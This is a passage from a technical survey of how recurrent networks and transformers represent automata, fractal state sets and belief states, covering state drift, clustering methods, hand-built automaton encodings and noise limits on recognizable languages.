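Far larger networks also learn the same task suddenly. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), van Rossem and Saxe trained a simple recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on "streaming parity", using all 2,046 strings of up to ten symbols. It generalized to strings of 10,000 symbols. At every epoch they extracted an automaton from the network, treating two hidden states as one if they lay within a small distance of each other.

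At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string, so the network had in effect memorized the answers. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until the automaton was finite. The error on longer strings then fell for all lengths at once. If every ten-symbol string shares its hidden state with some shorter string, adding another symbol leads to an existing state, where the output is already correct. The finished automaton still had many more than two states, but minimization reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

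Nothing in the loss asks for mergers, so van Rossem and Saxe looked for their cause in gradient descent. Their model follows the hidden states of two strings that happen to lie close together. If both strings need the same output and one already has it, moving the other state towards the first also improves its output, because nearby states give nearby outputs. They solved the equations for the final distance and found that two states merge only if the strings require the same output after every shared continuation, and if

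C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

N is the number of such continuations in the training data, and G is the factor, below 1, by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step. C is an unknown constant, m is the length of the shorter string, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. With n = 0 and m = 8, the last factor is 256 for G = 0.5 and 2.3 for G = 0.9. Mergers should therefore need a lot of data and small initial weights, and should begin with the longer strings.

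The experiments agree with the model on each point. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged had the same future outputs, and mergers appeared only above a certain string length. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the size of the training set and the initial weights, all the networks fitted their training strings, but their accuracy on 30 strings of length 100 jumped from chance to perfect across a sharp boundary. Results were similar with tanh units and with randomly generated automata. Since C is unknown, the model explains why there is a boundary and which way it moves, but not where it lies. The model also covers only pairs of neighbouring states, and it must assume that the two states learn at different speeds to explain why they first move apart into the tree.

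"Phase transition" describes that boundary well, because two settings of the experiment act like temperature and pressure, and the outcome changes in kind when they cross a line. The term describes a single run less well. In the model, the distance between two merging states shrinks smoothly and exponentially, with no critical moment, and the error drops when enough pairs have become close. Pollack's transition, by contrast, took place within one run, at a definite point on the path of the weights.

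Before it succeeded, Pollack's network had too few distinct states in the long run, because odd and even strings collapsed onto one point, and it improved by separating them. The larger network had the opposite problem, with a separate state for every string it had seen, and improved by merging them. By the argument of Tino and colleagues, the larger network must also have crossed a bifurcation, because small weights leave the map for the symbol 1 with a single attractor and a finite parity machine needs that map to have a cycle. The bifurcation need not have happened when the error fell.

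## Fractal state sets and non-regular languages, 1991–1998

Pollack's parity network ended in a cycle of two values, one for each state of the parity automaton. When Pollack trained networks on Tomita's seven sets of example strings, he expected their hidden states to form a few tight clusters that likewise matched the states of an automaton. Only two of the seven networks formed such clusters. In three others, the number of distinct hidden states seemed unlimited.

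### Seven sets of example strings

The networks had three state units, one accept unit and 32 weights. Pollack trained them with his backspace method, running each problem ten times from random starting weights for up to 1,000 epochs. A run counted as converged if the network's output was above 0.6 for every string it should accept and below 0.4 for every string it should reject. The last column describes the hidden states of an earlier network for each set, plotted for all strings of up to ten symbols.

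| Training set | Runs that converged | Mean epochs | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 54 | clusters |
| 2 | 20% | 787 | narrow "ravines" |
| 3 | 70% | 213 | apparently unlimited |
| 4 | 100% | 251 | clusters |
| 5 | 80% | 637 | narrow "ravines" |
| 6 | 0% | – | apparently unlimited |
| 7 | 50% | 595 | apparently unlimited |

The earlier network for set 6 needed several restarts and thousands of epochs. The one for set 2 kept accepting the string 110101010 until Pollack added 110 and 11010 to the strings it was trained to reject. Such networks can probably learn set 6, because Blair and Pollack later trained a smaller network on it in 200 epochs, using the full gradient over each string instead of the backspace.

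Pollack charted the networks' answers to every string of up to nine symbols to see which languages they had learned. None of the seven had learned the smallest automaton for its set. Even the network for set 1, where the intended language is strings of 1s, accepted a 0 followed by a long run of 1s. It had no trap state, so it could recover from a symbol that should have ruled the string out. Pollack pointed out that other methods had a trap state built in. Tomita's program, for example, started with one and never changed it.

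Pollack then counted the states that each network could reach. His program searched much like the grid procedure and treated all states inside the same small cube of side ε as one. For an automaton, the count stops growing once ε is small enough to separate its states. For some networks, the count kept growing. For the network trained on set 7, he estimated a correlation dimension of 1.4, meaning that the share of pairs of states closer together than ε shrinks like ε¹·⁴. Each halving of ε then multiplies the number of cubes by about 2.6 or more. The factor would be 2 for a curve and 4 for a surface, so the states form a fractal, a set between a curve and a surface in dimension. States on their way to a fixed point also fill new cubes as ε falls, but they add only a constant number per halving, so they cannot explain this growth.

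### Why reading all strings traces out a fractal

Pollack recognized the pictures from Barnsley's work on iterated function systems. Barnsley drew fractals by starting with a point, repeatedly applying randomly chosen affine maps (each a matrix multiplication followed by a shift), and plotting each result. Without its logistic function, Pollack's network applies one affine map per symbol, so feeding it every possible string amounts to the same procedure.

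The earlier recognizer, which maps its state z to z/3 on the symbol 0 and to (z + 2)/3 on the symbol 1, shows how the fractal arises. The last symbol's map is applied last, so every string ending in 0 finishes in the bottom third of the interval from 0 to 1, and every string ending in 1 finishes in the top third. The symbol before it determines whether the state lies in the bottom or top third of that third, and so on. The strings of n symbols therefore finish in 2ⁿ separate intervals of length 3⁻ⁿ. The whole set consists of two copies of itself, each a third of the size. The number of intervals doubles each time their length shrinks to a third, so the set has dimension log 2/log 3, about 0.63.

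The same happens with any contractions. If each map multiplies distances by at most c < 1, two strings that share their last k symbols lead to states no farther apart than cᵏ times the width of the state space. The hidden state then records the string, with recent symbols setting its coarse position and older ones the fine detail.

A network with a fractal set of states can still recognize a regular language. If the recognizer above accepts when z is greater than 1/2, it accepts exactly the strings that end in 1, which a two-state automaton can also recognize. The dimension of 1.4 for the hidden states of Pollack's network therefore does not determine whether its language is regular.

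The analogy with Barnsley's systems is also loose for trained networks. The logistic function makes the maps nonlinear, and Blair and Pollack found that the maps in their networks were generally not contractions. When maps are not contractions, the states reached from the starting point may cover only part of the system's attractor.

### A recognizer for balanced parentheses

Pollack also hand-built a recognizer whose language is certainly not regular. Its state is a single number z, which starts at 1. An opening parenthesis halves z, and a closing parenthesis doubles it modulo 2, so that 2 becomes 0. The recognizer accepts a string if z ends above 0.75. The two strings below both contain two opening and two closing parentheses, but only the first is balanced.

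| Symbols read | z for (()) | z for)( |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Result | accept | reject |

When d parentheses are open, z is 2⁻ᵈ, so z works as a counter. A closing parenthesis when none are open changes z from 1 to 0, and z then stays at 0 whatever follows. Zero is therefore a trap state, which Pollack's trained networks lacked.

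The counter needs more precision as nesting gets deeper. An error e made at depth d doubles with every closing parenthesis and reaches 2ᵈe by the time the string is balanced. This must be less than 0.25, the distance between 1 and the threshold, so e must be below 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁺²⁾. That limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ at depth 20 and 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ at depth 50. The trap is even more sensitive to error. If z is 0.999 when it should be 1, an extra closing parenthesis gives 1.998 instead of 0, and the recognizer wrongly accepts the string.

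Pollack called this state set fractal because halving maps it into itself. Its dimension is zero, however, because it contains only 0 and the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and each halving of ε adds just one more cube. No finite automaton recognizes this network's language, yet the recognizer for strings ending in 1, whose language is regular, has a state set of dimension 0.63. The dimension of the state set therefore does not indicate the class of the language.

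### The decision boundary and the class of the language

Pollack hypothesized that the class of language a network recognizes depends on how the decision boundary cuts the attractor. Under this hypothesis, the language is regular if the boundary passes between separate limit points or cycles, context-free if it cuts a self-similar region, and context-sensitive if it cuts a chaotic one. (Context-sensitive languages are a larger class than context-free ones and include, for example, the language whose members each consist of a string followed by an exact copy of itself.) He called for someone to prove or disprove the six theorems he thought the hypothesis implied.

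Taken literally, the claim about self-similar regions is false. The maps z/3 and (z + 2)/3 produce about the simplest self-similar set there is. Suppose the recognizer accepts when z is greater than some threshold t. If t is rational, its base-3 digits eventually repeat, so a finite automaton reading the string backwards can compare it with those digits, and the language is regular. But the set contains uncountably many possible thresholds, and each gives a different language. There are only countably many context-free or context-sensitive languages, so almost all of these thresholds produce languages that are neither.

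In the parentheses recognizer, the threshold could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1 without changing the language. The language is non-regular because the doubling map can enlarge a difference at any depth, however small, until it reaches the threshold. The hypothesis concerned the attractor and the boundary, but the language also depends on how the maps move states across that boundary.

In *Dynamical recognizers*, Moore (1998) kept Pollack's definition but classified languages by the type of map instead of the type of attractor. He allowed decision functions made of finitely many inequalities and asked which languages can be recognized with linear, piecewise-linear, polynomial and "elementary" maps (which include exponentials and trigonometric functions).

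Linear maps with integer coefficients recognize every regular language and many others. One of these others, which is not context-free, contains the strings made of a word, a marker and the same word again. A linear recognizer encodes each copy as the digits of a number and compares the two numbers at the end. Moore conjectured that these maps cannot recognize balanced parentheses, because they cannot detect partway through a string that it has closed more parentheses than it has opened. Piecewise-linear maps, as in Pollack's recognizer, and quadratic maps can recognize balanced parentheses. Piecewise-linear maps can also recognize every language that a deterministic stack machine can. They store the stack in the digits of a number, and Moore showed that if the gaps between the possible values are wide enough, removing the wrong symbol moves the number far outside its normal range.

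Some context-free languages are out of reach for piecewise-linear maps and for polynomial maps of any degree. One consists of a list of words followed by a final word that must be the reverse of some word on the list. A stack machine can recognize it by guessing which word to store. A recognizer that cannot guess has to remember the whole list:

1. With two symbols there are 1,024 words of length ten, and the list may contain any subset of them. After reading the list, the recognizer must be able to tell 2¹⁰²⁴ subsets apart, or about 10³⁰⁸.
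2. Each possible final word divides the state space into the states from which it leads to acceptance and the rest. If the maps and the decision function are quadratic, a polynomial of degree 2¹¹ = 2,048 marks the border.
3. A theorem of Warren limits the number of regions into which m polynomials of degree D can divide a d-dimensional space to (4emD/d)ᵈ. For 1,024 polynomials of degree 2,048 in three dimensions, that is about 4 × 10²⁰.

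Higher dimensions and degrees only postpone the problem, since the number of subsets grows far faster with word length than the number of regions.

Linear maps can thus recognize some languages that are not context-free, while polynomial maps of every degree fail to recognize some context-free languages. The language classes in Pollack's hypothesis, which come from the theory of stacks and tapes, do not match the classes that simple maps recognize. Moore's limits do not apply directly to Pollack's networks, because those use the logistic function, which is an elementary map. Moore could not give an example of a language that elementary maps cannot recognize when their constants derive from integers. With arbitrary real constants, they recognize every language, because the digits of a single constant can encode the answer for every string.

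All these recognizers rely on exact arithmetic. Moore cites Casey's result that with noise, a fixed-dimension recognizer can handle strings of arbitrary length only if the language is regular.

### Blair and Pollack's test for regularity

The question remained whether the networks trained on Tomita's strings had learned regular languages. Blair and Pollack published a test for this in 1997. Their networks had two hidden tanh units and 17 adjustable numbers, including the starting point. The test builds a series of automata that describe the network in increasing detail:

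1. Lay a grid of r × r points over the state space and round each result of an input map to the nearest grid point.
2. Find all grid points that some string reaches from the starting point.
3. Divide these points into two parts, those at which the network accepts and those at which it rejects.
4. Split any part whose points go to different parts on the same symbol, as in minimization.
5. Draw an automaton with one state per part and an arrow wherever a symbol takes some point of one part into another. If each state has only one arrow per symbol, stop. Otherwise return to step 4.

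If the procedure stops in this way without any rounding, all states in a part behave alike, so the automaton agrees with the network on every string. If the language is not regular, the splitting never ends. On the parentheses recognizer, for example, the first round separates 1 from all other values, the second splits off 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on.

The splitting must end on a grid because a grid has finitely many points. Blair and Pollack therefore ran the test at 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 points and compared the sizes of the resulting automata. Equal sizes suggest a regular language, and a large increase suggests a non-regular one. They trained one network on each set and repeated the test every 200 epochs.

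| Training set | Epochs to learn the set | States at 200 × 200 | States at 500 × 500 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | non-regular after 10,000 epochs |
| 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | non-regular after 10,000 epochs |
| 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 states on both grids at 400 epochs |
| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | – |
| 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 states on both grids at 600 epochs |
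| 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | non-regular after 10,000 epochs |

All seven networks fitted their training strings. Those for sets 1, 4, 5 and 6 ended up recognizing regular languages, but those for sets 2, 3 and 7 did not.

Blair and Pollack traced the change in the network for set 4 to a single epoch. After epoch 371, the automaton on the finer grid had up to 2,564 states. One epoch later, after the weights had moved a total distance of 0.004, the test stopped after three steps with the four-state automaton that Tomita had found for strings without 000. The first step separated accepted from rejected states. The second split off the accepted states for strings ending in 00, from which another 0 leads to rejection, and the third split off those for strings ending in a single 0. As in the parity network, a tiny change in the weights completely changed the network's behavior on long strings, although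 the network had already fitted the training set.

The states of the network for set 5 looked like scattered points without clusters, yet the test found an automaton with seven states, three more than the minimum. Judging by eye, as Pollack had done, would have wrongly grouped this network with the infinite-state ones.

Blair and Pollack concluded that a small network can fit Tomita's few examples more easily with a non-regular language than with the small automaton he had in mind. They suggested that larger training sets might prevent this, and stressed that their test provides strong evidence but not proof. A perfect test seems unlikely, since Moore proved that no algorithm can decide whether a recognizer's language is regular, even for linear maps with integer coefficients.

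Comparing two grids could also miss some non-regular networks. A grid with r points per side can represent only about log₂ r depths of the parentheses recognizer, so going from 200 to 500 points would add only one or two states. The growth in the table was much larger, which suggests that networks 2, 3 and 7 were doing something more complicated than counting. Researchers later trained networks that counted, using strings of n a's followed by n b's.

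### Fractal belief states in transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found a theoretically predicted fractal inside a transformer. A transformer processes all positions in parallel instead of carrying a hidden state from step to step. At each position, its attention heads add up information from earlier positions.

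The training data came from a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random between a few internal states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer who knows the source but sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each internal state. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities η the belief state. When the symbol x arrives, Bayes' rule updates it to

η′ = η Tₓ / (sum of the entries of η Tₓ)

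Entry (i, j) of the matrix Tₓ is the probability that the source, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Each symbol defines one map on belief states, and the maps are applied in the order of the string, so they form an iterated function system. For the source Mess3, which has three internal states and three symbols, the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Predicting its strings as well as possible takes infinitely many states, though three are enough to generate them.

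Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3. They used linear regression to look for the belief states in its 64-dimensional activations, and recovered the fractal that those states form. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and it also appeared in the 80% of the data they had left out of the regression. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to different strings, the regression placed every point in the middle of the triangle.

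This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in Mess3 the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief state. Any network that predicts the next symbol well must therefore have this information in its last layer. Better evidence that transformers keep track of belief states came from a source that emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or. It has a finite set of 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The match required combining activations from all layers, since no single layer contained the full set of belief states.

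Both the belief states and Pollack's hidden states arise from applying one map per symbol in every possible order. Pollack's maps came from the network itself, and the fractal was a surprise, but Shai and colleagues used the ideal observer's maps, so they could calculate the fractal before they looked for it. An infinite set of states is correct for Mess3, whereas Pollack's network for set 7 had an unlimited number of states where five would do. No boundary divides the belief states into accepted and rejected, so the fractal does not show that a language belongs to a particular class.

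Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer computes the belief states by updating them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a one-layer transformer does on Mess3. Each symbol contributes a vector pointing to one corner of the triangle, and attention adds these vectors with weights that shrink by a constant factor ζ per step back in the string. In one of their settings, ζ was 0.55. The sum is the same as the result of applying, for each symbol in turn,

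r → ζr + v

where v is the vector for that symbol. These are contractions, so attention produces a fractal in parallel that a recurrent network would build step by step. But it is the wrong fractal, because Bayes' rule also divides by a total that depends on the earlier symbols, and a fixed weighted sum cannot do that. The feedforward layer after attention then bends this fractal into approximately the correct one. For some versions of Mess3, ζ is negative, and the weights should alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, and a transformer with one attention head did worse on these versions, while one with two heads matched the theory.

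Recurrent networks also represent belief states. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a gated memory. In both, the activations fitted the predicted belief states better than they fitted an approximation based on the last three symbols.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear regression recovers belief states from the activations of Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose language model, when the prompt contains a sequence from a hidden Markov model, a kind of source the model had not been trained on. For most sources the activations gave a better estimate of the belief state than the true next-symbol probabilities did. Mess3 was the exception, as one would expect if its next-symbol probabilities already contain the belief state.

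*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight possible values in ordinary-looking text and found that a control could also infer its value fairly well. Each word carried some evidence about the current value, so after enough words there was little need to remember the previous value. Recovering a belief state from a model's activations is therefore not enough to show that the model updates it step by step.

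## State drift on long strings and its remedies, 1992–1999

The recognizer for balanced parentheses needs more precision with every level of nesting. A network for a regular language needs only a few hidden states, which it can keep far apart. Yet many networks that classified every training string correctly still failed on much longer strings because of state drift, in which the hidden states gradually leave the regions that represent the states of the automaton.

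### Clusters that merge

Zeng, Goodman and Smyth described the drift in detail in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993). They trained second-order networks with four or five hidden units on Tomita's languages 1, 4, 5 and 7, and on a toy vending machine that accepts any sequence of coins worth more than 30 cents. Each training set held 100 to 300 random strings with a maximum length between 10 and 20, and the networks learned each set in under 500 epochs.

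For language 4, the strings without 000, the training set had 100 strings of up to 15 symbols. After 52 epochs the network had learned them all, and its hidden states lay in well-separated clusters. On strings of up to 50 symbols, the hidden states left these clusters after about the fifteenth symbol, moving along curves and filling the space between them until the clusters were indistinguishable. The same happened in 14 of the 15 successfully trained networks. That count excludes the vending machine, which accepts every long string and so requires no long-term memory.

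Zeng and colleagues report that accuracy fell substantially with string length, but give no error rates by length. Omlin and Giles's best-trained networks misclassified about one in 22 strings of 1,000 symbols.

In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, Manolios and Fanelli (1994) trained networks with additive weights only on short strings and tested them on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. The networks often classified every test string correctly, so training on short strings commonly leads to drift but doesn't always do so.

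### How errors build up

Take a reference point for each automaton state, such as the centre of its cluster. Let p be the reference point for the current state and p′ the one for the next. The input map f of the current symbol should send p to p′, but misses by at most e. Inside the cluster, f multiplies distances by at most L. If the hidden state x is at a distance d from p, then

|f(x) − p′| ≤ |f(x) − f(p)| + |f(p) − p′| ≤ Ld + e

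Starting from d = 0, the error after t symbols is at most e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹). If L is below 1, this sum never exceeds e/(1 − L), however long the string. If L is 1 or more, it has no limit. With e = 0.01, the bound is:

| L | After 15 symbols | After 50 symbols | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.32 | 11.6 | none |

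If the network makes a mistake when the error reaches 0.5, none of the four cases would fail on training strings of up to 15 symbols, but the last could fail from the nineteenth symbol on.

In the one-unit parity network with gain g = 2, L is about 0.17 near the stable values ±0.96, so errors of 0.01 at every step never add up to more than about 0.012. L is larger further from these values and exceeds 1 when x is within 0.44 of zero, so the network tolerates errors of up to 0.26 per step but not much larger ones.

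An L below 1 does not by itself keep the states separate. At g = 0.9, L is at most 0.9 everywhere, but the map for the symbol 0 sends 0.5 to 0.42. If 0.5 is the reference point for "even", e is about 0.08 and e/(1 − L) is about 0.8. This bound is larger than the distance to the "odd" side, so it does not guarantee that the two states stay separate, and they do merge. The plots of Zeng and colleagues, in which the clusters run together in the middle, look more like this case than like exponential growth. For the states to stay separate on strings of any length, each loop of the automaton needs its own attractor, as in the networks of Tino and colleagues.

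Training does not directly reward an L below 1, because the loss depends only on strings up to the training length. Watrous and Kuhn set a strict stopping criterion of 10⁻¹⁰, believing it might preserve accuracy on very long strings, but one of their networks still failed on a long string of 1s. A closer fit to the training strings can reduce e without bringing L below 1.

### Hard thresholds with a substitute gradient

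If every hidden unit could take only two values, errors could not accumulate. Replacing the sigmoid with a step function would achieve this, but the step function's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so it gives gradient descent no information. Zeng and colleagues first tried adding the step function after ordinary training. The network for language 4 fell from 100% to 85% correct on its own training set, and did worse on longer strings. Training had not constrained where the clusters formed, so a cut at 0.5 on every unit did not return the states to the cluster centres.

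They therefore kept the threshold in the loop during training as well:

hᵢ(t) = f( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Sⱼ(t−1) )

Sᵢ(t) = 0.8 if hᵢ(t) ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0.2

Here f is the logistic function and w is the weight matrix for the current symbol. Only the rounded values S pass to the next step. When computing weight changes, the training rule replaces the missing slope of the threshold with the slope of f. Zeng and colleagues call the result a "pseudo gradient", since it is not the true gradient of the error. It indicates which way to move h and how close h is to the threshold. After training, f is unnecessary because the sign of the weighted sum determines S.

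On language 4, with the same training set and number of units as before, the new network succeeded after 27 epochs. It used six combinations of unit values, and minimizing this six-state machine gave the correct four-state automaton. Results on the other languages were similar. On average the method took about 30% more epochs than ordinary training. That comparison slightly favors ordinary training, which stopped when every output was within 0.2 of its target, while the new network had to classify every training string correctly.

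Rounding sets both L and e to zero, as long as no h crosses 0.5 by mistake, so the hidden state cannot drift. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a network that has learned the target automaton will classify strings of any length correctly. But the training set may also fit a different automaton, and a network that learned that one would make the same mistakes at every length. Rounding also limits the number of states: four units give at most 16 combinations, and a larger automaton needs more units. Zeng and colleagues answer that an unrounded network may start with more states, but loses the ability to tell them apart as the string grows.

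In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen objected that efficient algorithms for learning regular languages already existed, and that the network does not really cluster its states, because the step function forces them into the corners of a cube, as in a digital circuit. The second objection is fair, and the name "self-clustering" is an overstatement. The first is weaker, because the algorithm Kolen cites, by Angluin, learns by asking a teacher questions, whereas these networks see only a fixed set of examples. Sun and colleagues point out that inferring a grammar from examples alone is hard in the worst case.

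The training rule is not limited to regular languages. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, suggested using it to train other networks with hard thresholds. Zeng (1994), in *Recurrent neural networks for grammatical inference*, added an external stack to learn context-free languages and a separate analog part to learn the probabilities of random sources.

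### Clustering during training

Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, criticized both existing ways of rounding. Rounding after training may group the wrong states together, because training does not encourage natural clusters. Rounding during training makes the error jump at some weights and stay flat between them, which rules out true gradient descent. Their system, DOLCE, places a smooth clustering step between the hidden units and the rest of the network and adjusts the clusters along with the weights.

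DOLCE treats each hidden state h as one of a finite set of true states cᵢ, plus Gaussian noise due to imperfect weights. It replaces h with a weighted average of the true states:

ĥ = Σᵢ cᵢ P(i | h), where P(i | h) is proportional to qᵢ σᵢ⁻ᴺ exp(−|h − cᵢ|² / 2σᵢ²)

N is the number of hidden units, qᵢ is the prior probability of state i, and σᵢ is the width of its cluster. Wide clusters overlap, so the average ĥ blends several of their centres. As the widths shrink, one cluster receives nearly all the probability and ĥ approaches its centre.

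The effect is easiest to see with one unit and two equally likely clusters at +c and −c, both of width σ. The formula then reduces to

ĥ = c tanh(ch/σ²)

This is another tanh unit, with slope c²/σ² at the midpoint. Applied repeatedly, it pulls every state to the middle when σ is larger than c and towards the nearer cluster when σ is smaller. DOLCE makes the variances σᵢ² proportional to the training error, so as the network learns, the slope in effect rises past the point at which attractors appear.

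Das and Mozer start with more clusters than the task should need. The training loss includes the entropy of the cluster probabilities qᵢ, which is lowest when one cluster has all the probability, so unnecessary clusters tend to drop out. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, centres, widths and probabilities together.

They tested DOLCE on Tomita's seven languages. Depending on the language, the training set had 50 to 150 strings, with a maximum length of 5 to 10 symbols. For each language they trained ten networks per method and counted errors on 3,000 new strings, half of them in the language. They compared five methods: no clustering, hard thresholds during training, clustering after training, and two versions of DOLCE. Both versions of DOLCE made fewer errors than the other methods, and the version described above consistently beat the simpler one, which ignored the classification error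 when forming clusters.

These results support clustering during training, but they are only indirect evidence about drift, because Das and Mozer do not report the lengths of the test strings. Their method also needs a training set without mistakes, since the clusters become sharp only as the training error approaches zero. For each language, they tuned the learning rate and the weight of the entropy term and restarted runs that did not reach zero error, and they did the same for the competing methods where it applied. In an early trial on predicting the steps of a software project, their method was at least three times more accurate than a standard recurrent network, although a small automaton is unlikely to describe such data.

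### Building the automaton into the weights

Omlin and Giles avoided learning altogether. In their 1996 paper on constructing automata in recurrent networks, Omlin and Giles turn a known automaton with n states into a second-order network with one logistic unit per state and one output unit. The unit for the current state should be near 1 and the others near 0. A single number H, the weight strength, sets all the weights:

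1. If a symbol leads from state j to state i, the weight from unit j to unit i for that symbol is H.
2. If a symbol leads out of state i, the weight from unit i to itself is −H, which switches the unit off.
3. All other weights between state units are 0, and every bias is −H/2.
4. The weight from unit j to the output unit is H if the symbol leads from j to an accepting state, and −H if not.

Each state unit then computes

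Sᵢ(t) = logistic( H (xᵢ − ½) )

where xᵢ adds up the previous values of the units from which the symbol leads to state i, and subtracts the unit's own previous value if the symbol leads out of i. The parity automaton becomes a network with two state units, "even" and "odd". Feed it a string of 1s, so that the two units should take turns at being high. At H = 3, the value of the unit that should be high falls from 0.82 to 0.72, 0.64, 0.59, 0.54 and 0.50 over the first six symbols. At H = 8 it stays at 0.98. The network has the right connections in both cases, and only the second one keeps its states.

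Suppose every low unit is at most ℓ and the high unit is at least u. Let r be the largest number of states from which any one symbol leads to the same next state. A unit that should be low receives at most rℓ, and the unit that should be high receives at least u − ℓ. The same limits therefore hold at every later step if

logistic( H (rℓ − ½) ) ≤ ℓ and logistic( H (u − ℓ − ½) ) ≥ u

These inequalities have a solution with ℓ below ½ and u above it only if H is large enough:

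| r | Smallest H, approximately |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 16.9 |

The output unit receives a signal from every state unit, so it also needs (n − 1)ℓ < u − ½, which raises H to about 11 for 100 states. In their proof, Omlin and Giles likewise bound the low and high signals by stable fixed points of the logistic function, and conclude that some finite H gives correct answers on strings of any length. Their first worst-case analysis assumes that every unit receives a low signal from all the others, as in the last row of the table. They then relax this assumption.

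In practice, weights smaller than the proof requires are enough. A network with a random 100-state automaton built into it was tested on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols for each value of the weight strength H from 0 to 7, in steps of 0.1. It did poorly at low values, improved sharply between 5 and 6, and made no errors above 6.3. The test covers strings of only one length, while the proof covers all lengths once H meets its condition.

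Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, then compared random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states. Although the theory predicts that H must grow with the size of the automaton, the required value was almost constant. In a random automaton, a given symbol usually sends only a few states to the same state, so r hardly grows. Omlin and Giles also found extreme automata for which H does grow. By the inequalities above, this should happen when a symbol sends nearly every state to the same one.

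Frasconi and colleagues had earlier built automata into networks with additive weights. By the formulas that Omlin and Giles quote, that construction needs up to 698 units and 21,594 weights for 100 states and two symbols. Omlin and Giles's second-order construction needs 101 units and programs at most 600 weights, apart from the biases. The drawback is that someone must already know the automaton. Omlin and Giles also used their construction to insert part of an automaton before training, which shortened the training in proportion to the knowledge inserted. Stability is no longer guaranteed in that case, since training can change the weights.

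### Which languages survive noise

These remedies work as long as errors are too small to carry a hidden state from one region into another. Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, studied networks in which random noise disturbs the hidden state at every step. A noisy network may give different answers to the same string, so they required it to accept every string in the language with a probability of at least ½ + ρ, and every other string with a probability of at most ½ − ρ, for some margin ρ > 0. They proved that, under mild conditions on the noise, a network with a bounded state space can recognize only regular languages, however small the noise is.

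The proof looks at the probability distribution of the hidden state after each string:

1. If one continuation makes the first of two strings acceptable and the second unacceptable, the acceptance probabilities must differ by at least 2ρ.
2. Reading the same symbols with the same noise can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. The distributions must therefore already differ by at least 2ρ before the continuation begins.
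3. Noise smooths the distributions, and in a bounded space only finitely many smoothed distributions can all differ from each other by that much.
4. The strings therefore fall into finitely many groups with the same future, and a finite automaton can do the same job.

The parentheses recognizer reaches this limit by depth 10. Its state is 2⁻⁹ at depth 9 and 2⁻¹⁰ at depth 10, a difference of just under 0.001. If noise distributed uniformly between −0.001 and 0.001 is added at every step, the distributions of the two states overlap by more than half. The recognizer then cannot reliably tell nine open parentheses from ten, because no way of processing the remaining symbols can accept with a probability of at least ¾ in one case and at most ¼ in the other.

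Claims that recurrent networks can do more than finite automata therefore depend on exact arithmetic. For example, Sun and colleagues describe Siegelmann and Pollack's method, which stores a stack in the digits of a single number and doubles any error whenever it removes a symbol. The theorem means that even a network with very little noise recognizes only a regular language when strings can be of any length. These constructions can still be useful, because the theorem sets no limit on the length of strings that the network can handle. Sun and colleagues observed a similar problem with length in training. Networks without a stack that learned a context-free language usually recognized it only up to a certain length, and needed further training on longer strings to go beyond it. Their solution was to attach an external stack.

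Recurrent networks can still recognize regular languages if the noise has a small enough upper bound. In Omlin and Giles's construction, noise that never exceeds 1/(4n) doesn't disrupt recognition once H is large enough, because the low units stay below 1/(2n) and the high unit stays above 1 − 1/(2n).

Gaussian noise has no such bound. Maass and Sontag (1999), in *Analog Neural Nets with Gaussian or Other Common Noise Distributions Cannot Recognize Arbitrary Regular Languages*, proved that it rules out most regular languages as well. A network with such noise can recognize a language only if, for some number k, the last k symbols determine whether any longer string belongs. "Strings that end in 1" meets this condition, but "strings that begin with 0" does not, and neither does any of Tomita's seven languages. This is because the noise can carry any hidden state into any region, so at every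 step there is at least some fixed probability c that two different pasts lead to the same distribution. After k steps the distributions differ by at most (1 − c)ᵏ, which eventually falls below 2ρ.

Noise can take a very long time to corrupt the state. Suppose it flips the sign of the parity network's state with probability p at each step, independently of earlier steps. The sign is then correct after n symbols with probability ½(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ). If p is 0.001, this probability falls to 75% after about 350 symbols. If a higher gain or less noise reduces p to one in a million, the same drop takes about 350,000 symbols.

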